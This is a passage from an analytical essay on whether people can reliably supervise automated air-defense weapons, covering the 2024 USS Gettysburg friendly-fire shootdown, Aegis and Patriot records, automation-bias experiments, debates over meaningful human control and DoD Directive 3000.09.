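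The Gettysburg had also reduced its radar coverage to let its helicopter land, and restored it only shortly before firing. Its crew mistook the jets for anti-ship cruise missiles. The crew of the first jet ejected before a missile destroyed it. The second missile passed one or two plane lengths behind the second jet and exploded in the water. The Gettysburg also targeted a third jet but did not fire. Someone called over the radio, "Stop shooting at us", but the battle watch captain did not order a ceasefire for almost five minutes.

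TWZ reports that the Gettysburg's IFF had been failing on and off and that the sailors on watch did not know it. The ship was in charge of the strike group's air defense but had spent only seven of the previous 45 days with the group. Investigators judged Hodges's decision to fire "neither responsible nor prudent" given all the information available to his ship. They also faulted the crew for relying too heavily on information from the ship's technology, according to Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps from Truman CSG* (2025).

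The Navy found the same IFF problem on other ships, and has spent more than $55 million since the accident correcting Aegis deficiencies. Kevin Eyer, a retired captain who commanded three Aegis cruisers, described the faults in more detail in Station HYPO's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears a Crown*, months before the Navy released its findings. In his account, Aegis automatically sends an encrypted IFF query before a shot, and will not fire at an aircraft that answers correctly. But the software sometimes delayed these answers, as well as the jets' position messages and reports from the sailors who monitor radar signals, and nobody had told the crew about these faults.

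Eyer also says that one operator had received a correct reply from the jet before the helicopter landed, and that another recognized the jet's radar but reported it only by pressing a button. If he is right, the crew had the best evidence on board but lost track of it amid computer reports and a noisy room. But he relied on informants, and the public accounts of the investigation confirm only the broad outline.

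Neither U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) nor press accounts of the heavily redacted report identify the Aegis setting in use. Investigators blamed the captain's decision to engage, which suggests that a person probably had to act before each launch. That would rule out Auto-Special.

The Vincennes crew overlooked correct data, while the Gettysburg crew trusted data that was wrong or incomplete. The Gettysburg crew's mistake is much closer to the Tornado case, in which a Patriot crew also treated the lack of an IFF reply as evidence of an enemy. Scharre thought the Navy's distrust of automation would prevent this kind of mistake. Ding's theory fits the Gettysburg case well, especially if Eyer is right that the Navy had known about one of the software faults since 2021.

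The Navy's other investigations from this deployment, which ended in May 2025, concern a collision and two jets that went overboard. They do not rule out a mistaken shot by another Aegis ship in 2025 or 2026, so the count of one accident is a minimum.

### How much are thirty years without an accident worth?

Scharre's 2018 claim that Aegis ships had gone nearly thirty years without another mistake like the Vincennes shootdown was correct as far as the public record shows, and the run continued for more than six years after he wrote. But a ship can shoot down the wrong aircraft only when it fires, and Aegis ships rarely fired at real attackers in those decades. The best-known case is from October 2016, when the destroyer USS Mason defended itself against missiles fired from Yemen.

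A clean record over a few engagements is weak evidence that the risk is low. Suppose each engagement independently has the same chance *p* of hitting a friendly or civilian aircraft. The chance of no accident in *n* engagements is then (1 − *p*)^*n*. The 95 percent upper bound on *p* is the value that makes this equal to 0.05, because with any higher risk, a clean record would be less than 5 percent likely. For small *p*, this bound is close to 3/*n*.

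After ten engagements without an accident, the error rate could therefore still be as high as 26 percent (the approximation gives 30). The Navy would have needed 15 accident-free engagements to rule out a rate as high as Patriot's in 2003, which was 18 percent, and about 300 to show that Aegis's rate was below 1 percent.

Aegis ships saw far more combat in the Red Sea. Houthi forces tried to attack Navy ships and aircraft more than 200 times between October 2023 and the Gettysburg accident, according to Air Force Times' description of a chart from the investigation. If each attempt had led to one engagement by an Aegis ship, one accident in 200 would be a rate of 0.5 percent, with an upper bound of about 2.4 percent. The number of engagements could be higher, because one attack may involve several missiles, or lower, because jets or other ships may stop an attack. The engagements were also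 not independent, because many ships shared the same faulty IFF software.

The Navy's 0.5 percent in the Red Sea can't be compared directly with Patriot's 18 percent, because Patriot's figure is a share of the times it fired, while the Navy's is a share of the attacks on it. More importantly, both figures depend on how many real missiles the enemy sends. If Patriot had made its two mistakes while facing 200 missiles instead of nine, its error rate would have been 1 percent, even with the same crews and software.

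The two systems also faced different targets. Patriot was mainly defending against ballistic missiles, which fly nothing like a jet, while the Gettysburg was looking for drones and cruise missiles, which are easier to mistake for a jet. A fairer comparison would count mistakes per friendly flight within range. Patriot's figure is about one in 20,500 sorties. Calculating the Navy's would require a count of the flights that passed near its ships in the Red Sea.

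## Can people supervise such weapons, and can the Aegis model be copied?

Scharre's case for Aegis depends on a well-trained crew being able to catch a machine's mistake in time. John Hawley, who led the Army's study of the Patriot shootdowns, came to doubt this after more than 35 years of work on air-defense systems. In *Patriot Wars*, he writes that people are "very poor" at supervising automation, and that in many respects it is unreasonable to expect them to do it reliably.

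### Boredom, then panic

The Army's study began with an email from Major General Michael Vane in 2004. He described a Patriot crew's day as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic", and asked how to make soldiers vigilant at the right moment.

Hawley's answer was discouraging. Staying alert while nothing happens is hard mental work, and people can't keep it up for long. A run of correct results makes them less careful, because checking starts to seem pointless. When something goes wrong, they notice it later and react more slowly than if they had been running the system by hand, since they first have to work out what is going on. Over months they also lose some of the skills they would need to take over. Simulators only partly make up for this, because the situations that most need a person are extreme and hard to train for.

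Better software may not help much either. Hawley borrows the design researcher Donald Norman's term "dangerous middle ground" for systems between manual control and automation good enough to need no operator. They work well enough to leave the crew with little to do, but still fail in unusual or ambiguous situations. Hawley concludes that an automated system with an inadequately trained crew is "a de facto fully automated system", whatever the official procedures require. He adds that he is no longer sure what adequate training for this job would be.

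That last doubt is the most serious one for Scharre because it applies even to good crews. Yet Hawley praised Aegis crews to him. Both views can be right if Aegis crews spend little time as passive monitors. Captains rarely activate weapons doctrine, so sailors still identify tracks and prepare shots themselves. The Navy would then be avoiding the vigilance problem more than solving it, and the protection would weaken if a ship under threat for weeks left Auto-Special on.

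Design may also explain some of what Scharre attributes to culture. Hawley's main complaint about Patriot's automatic mode is that it is mostly "all-or-none", giving operators few points at which to influence an engagement. An Aegis captain, by contrast, can choose a separate setting for each doctrine statement.

### What the Army changed

Hawley had warned about these problems in an unpublished 1992 paper. An Army investigator later told him that the paper had predicted everything that happened to Patriot in 2003.

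The Air Force, which has operational control of Patriot units, made the quickest reform. After the Hornet shootdown, it barred them from firing without its specific approval, even in self-defense. Ballistic missiles often arrive too soon to get that approval, so Hawley thinks the order in effect took Patriot out of the war. Luckily, no more missiles came. Similar restrictions were still in place when he wrote in 2017.

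The Army made subtler changes. Hawley thinks the most important was accepting that the system can be wrong. The Army added oversight of the decision to fire, included incidents like those of 2003 in training, and taught crews to question how the system had classified a track. But it did not substantially lengthen the training, and soldiers still moved to other jobs before they became truly proficient. In tests of new Patriot software, the same kinds of incidents kept happening, especially when the testers departed from the script.

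Hawley does not want to eliminate automation. He says a saturation attack could overwhelm both people who approve every shot and people who distrust the system so much that they keep holding it back. The distrust Scharre admired at Dahlgren could therefore lead to the loss of a ship in the kind of attack for which the Navy created Auto-Special.

### Cadets and wrong advice

The cadet experiment by Kahn and colleagues offers some evidence on whether military education reduces automation bias. In May 2025 they tested 236 West Point cadets and compared them with 702 members of the public from nine countries, who had done the same task in 2022. Everyone in the public group was 25 or younger and had attended university.

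Participants judged whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile from the shape of its wings and tail. After five practice rounds they did ten more, with a limit of 7 or 10 seconds and part of the aircraft hidden. In most rounds they then received a recommendation from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the advice was right and whether they described the adviser as extensively tested or still in testing.

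In the easier rounds, where participants could check the answer themselves, cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9 percent of trials and the public in 9.0 percent. Those are percentages of all trials, including those in which the AI was right. When the AI was wrong, the estimated chance of switching to its answer was about 8 percent for cadets and 18 percent for the public.

The cadets were also much better at the task. They got 77 percent of the practice rounds right, while the public got 52 percent, about what guessing would produce, and so had good reason to take advice. The gap in automation bias remained after the researchers controlled for practice scores, but the groups also differed in other ways, including nationality and the year of the survey. The researchers acknowledge that they therefore can't establish that military training made the difference.

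They also report that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45 percent of trials, which they interpret as algorithm aversion. This figure is hard to trust because it is based on 516 cadet trials, and an even split between the experiment's nine conditions would have produced about 524 easier rounds with AI advice in total. The 516 trials therefore probably include rounds in which the cadet already agreed with the AI and had nothing to change.

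Cadets changed their answers almost twice as often when the researchers described the adviser as extensively tested. Kahn and colleagues see this as well-calibrated trust, and relying more on a tested system is sensible. But the Patriot crews of 2003 had also heard that their system was reliable. Officers who adjust their trust to what the institution tells them will misjudge a system when that information is wrong.

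The survey took a median of 12 minutes. It measured whether people accept a wrong label, as the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado did. It did not measure whether they stay alert through a long watch or notice a problem the machine has not flagged, and Hawley's main objection is about those two abilities.

### Has air defense lowered the standard?

Hawley also complains that nobody has clearly defined the "positive human control" required of air-defense systems. He writes that developers and users insist they meet the requirement, even if that means little more than having "a warm body" at the console.

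Bode and Watts (2021), in *Meaning-less Human Control*, turn this complaint into a general argument. At least 89 militaries use air-defense systems. They argue that as these systems took over more tasks, operators moved from active control to passive supervision, and militaries came to see the smaller role as normal. No government openly chose this standard, but Bode and Watts fear it will undercut "meaningful human control", the principle that campaigners and some governments want to write into a treaty on autonomous weapons.

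Their evidence is a catalogue of automated features in 28 air-defense systems and a closer study of four systems that shot down the wrong aircraft. Those four are Aegis (in the Vincennes case), Patriot, and the systems that destroyed Malaysia Airlines Flight 17 over Ukraine in 2014 and Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752 near Tehran in 2020.

These cases are better evidence that human control can fail than that standards for it have declined. Bode and Watts chose systems that had failed, and showing a trend would require a comparison with earlier practice. With Patriot, control loosened when the Army came to rely on an automatic mode it had first advised against, then tightened when the Air Force imposed stricter limits than before. The Vincennes is also a weak example of machines displacing people, because its crew classified the aircraft and its captain decided to fire.

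Bode and Watts want a treaty that makes meaningful human control a legal obligation, and they want governments to open their current practices to scrutiny. Operators would need to understand how the system chooses targets and where it tends to go wrong, know enough about the situation to question its choices, and be able to abort an attack. Bode and Watts consider training necessary but warn that it will not solve every problem.

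A defender of Aegis could reply that a warship is a special case, because it uses automation to protect itself and nearby ships, within limits that its captain has approved. Even some opponents of autonomous weapons allow for such cases. *We Shot the Wrong People* (Ramos, 2026) argues against autonomous weapons in close ground combat but accepts that they may work over open ocean or in structured airspace. In 2009, when Ramos was leading a Ranger platoon in Afghanistan, his snipers, machine gunners and intercepted radio messages all pointed to the same enemy position. He authorized fire, but the position was wrong, and two Rangers were hurt. He thinks AI that flagged contradictions might have helped him, but he would still leave the decision to a person.

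But the sea and sky can be crowded too. The Vincennes shot down an airliner that had just left a busy airport, and the Gettysburg fired at jets returning to their own carrier. Bode and Watts accept that air-defense systems operate within controlled limits, but still think the human role is inadequate.

The disagreement is largely about when a person has to exercise control. A captain who approves, tests and activates a doctrine statement has already exercised a great deal of control over the weapon before any target appears. Bode and Watts give most weight to control at the moment of use. By their standard, Auto-Special fails under saturation attack, the situation it is meant for, because the crew cannot question each target. Hawley would accept a high level of automation in that situation because people could not keep up.

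### Rules a crew can read

Setting the rules in advance gives a captain meaningful control because people can read those rules. A review board can see what a doctrine statement covers, and the crew can test it safely before using it. Machine learning removes much of this ability to inspect and test. Developers train the software on examples, and it learns to tell targets apart in ways that even they may be unable to explain.

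*Hands on the Trigger* (April 2026), by the Washington advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), contrasts Aegis and Patriot with learned models. Investigators could trace the logic of the two older systems after an accident. A learned model may give wrong answers with high confidence in conditions unlike its training data, and the operator gets no warning. ARI's example is Maven, the Pentagon's image-analysis software. Its first training data came from Afghanistan, so it was of little use for monitoring refugees in Ukraine until the military collected satellite images of that country. An enemy can also cause such errors deliberately. Researchers have put pieces of tape on a stop sign and made image-recognition software mistake it for a speed limit sign.

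ARI argues that once a military has fielded a system, the conditions for meaningful oversight are "largely fixed". It wants Congress to require evidence of reliability and explainability before the Pentagon awards a contract. This fits Ding's view that accidents begin in procurement, but more can change after fielding than ARI suggests. Aegis officers rewrite their firing rules before a deployment, and even Maven improved with new data. A ship's officers can change a rule themselves, though, while changing a learned model requires new data, its developers and more testing.

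ARI also proposes a law giving a person at least five seconds to decide before an autonomous weapon attacks. It would exempt time-critical defensive systems, which presumably include Aegis. The five-second minimum has weak support. It rests partly on a laboratory study of drivers in automated cars, and ARI itself says that manual and automatic modes become indistinguishable in practice at ten seconds or less. ARI also cites Hawley for the claim that the Tornado crew had less than ten seconds, but Hawley's paper gives no such figure, and the British inquiry estimated about a minute.

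A military could combine the two approaches by putting readable rules around a learned model. The model would identify each track, and an Aegis-style statement would restrict where the weapon could fire and what it could fire at. That would at least limit the damage from a mistake. But identification was already the weak point on the Vincennes and the Gettysburg, and a crew that can't see why the model produced a label will have more trouble knowing when to doubt that label.

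### Judging the institution with the machine

Thomas Dietterich, a computer scientist at Oregon State University, drew a more hopeful lesson from Scharre's account of Aegis. In *Robust human organizations* (AIhub, 2019), he proposes that people and AI systems should together form a high-reliability organization. The software would monitor for anomalies and near misses, including in its own behavior, and would use several different models so that an error in one would not necessarily decide the outcome. It would also monitor the crew for overconfidence or fading attention, and could halt operations, as any person in such an organization can.

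On the Vincennes, software like this might have warned the captain that the airliner was climbing. But a false alarm that halted a ship's defenses during a real attack could be fatal, and Dietterich does not discuss how to balance those risks.

Dietterich would also keep AI out of settings where the organization around it can't be reliable. Police in South Wales used face recognition at 15 public events and found 234 wanted people, but had 2,451 false alarms, so 91 percent of the alerts were wrong. He thinks a careful police force could cope by checking each alert, but an officer wearing a camera with the same software and facing someone who may be armed could not. An Aegis ship has ten or twelve people on watch who can question a track, while a soldier using an autonomous weapon under fire may have nobody to ask.

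Nathan Wood (2024), in *Reliability Standards for (Autonomous) Weapons*, argues that a weapon can be called reliable only for a particular task in the hands of particular users. A trained marine may get better results from a rifle in a sandy desert than a novice would, because the marine keeps the sand out. An anti-radiation missile generally homes in on the strongest radio source it finds, military or civilian. If it hits a civilian one, Wood blames the people who used it there, since the missile behaved predictably.

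He applies the same reasoning to software that nobody can fully explain. He points out that a combat dog's mind is just as opaque, yet the dog can be highly reliable and its owner may know very well what it will do. This supports Scharre's focus on institutions, but it also means that a good record with one crew is weak evidence about another. A handler can get to know one dog over several years, whereas an update can change a model's behavior overnight on every ship that uses it, and few crews see enough combat to relearn how it behaves.

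Building such institutions is slow. Hawley notes that several high-reliability organizations had to create subcultures that often put them at odds with their parent organizations. The Pentagon is now in a hurry to bring its scattered drone programs under a new Autonomous Warfare Command. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the command is due to reach initial operating capability by October 2027.

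In the memo, the leaders setting up the command also tell their team to direct the services on career fields for robotics. Specialist careers could fix one problem Hawley complained about, that soldiers leave Patriot jobs before they master them. But the command's mission is to build cheap unmanned systems quickly and in large numbers, while the Navy gives each Aegis ship an experienced captain and months of preparation.

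### Directive 3000.09

US policy treats supervised defensive weapons as a special case. Directive 3000.09 normally requires senior officials to review an autonomous weapon before formal development and again before fielding. The directive's current public text, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), exempts some operator-supervised weapons from this review. They must be used for local defense of crewed ships, vehicles or bases against time-critical or saturation attacks, and may target only objects such as missiles, not people.

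The exemption covers only the review. *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive* (Garamone, 2023) reports that anyone who authorizes or operates such a weapon must still take appropriate care and follow the law of war, safety rules and rules of engagement. But the exemption makes sense only if the operator can really supervise the weapon, which Hawley doubts.

Outsiders can't easily tell how strict the review is for other weapons. According to DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023), Pentagon officials repeatedly declined to discuss specific weapons in the review process.

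The 2023 text may also be out of date. On 5 June 2026 a presidential memorandum gave the secretary of defense 90 days to update the directive and required yearly reviews after that, according to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*. The update was still pending on 24 July, when Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* appeared. It is unconfirmed whether the Pentagon met the early September deadline, so the exemption for supervised defensive weapons may no longer stand as of December 2026.
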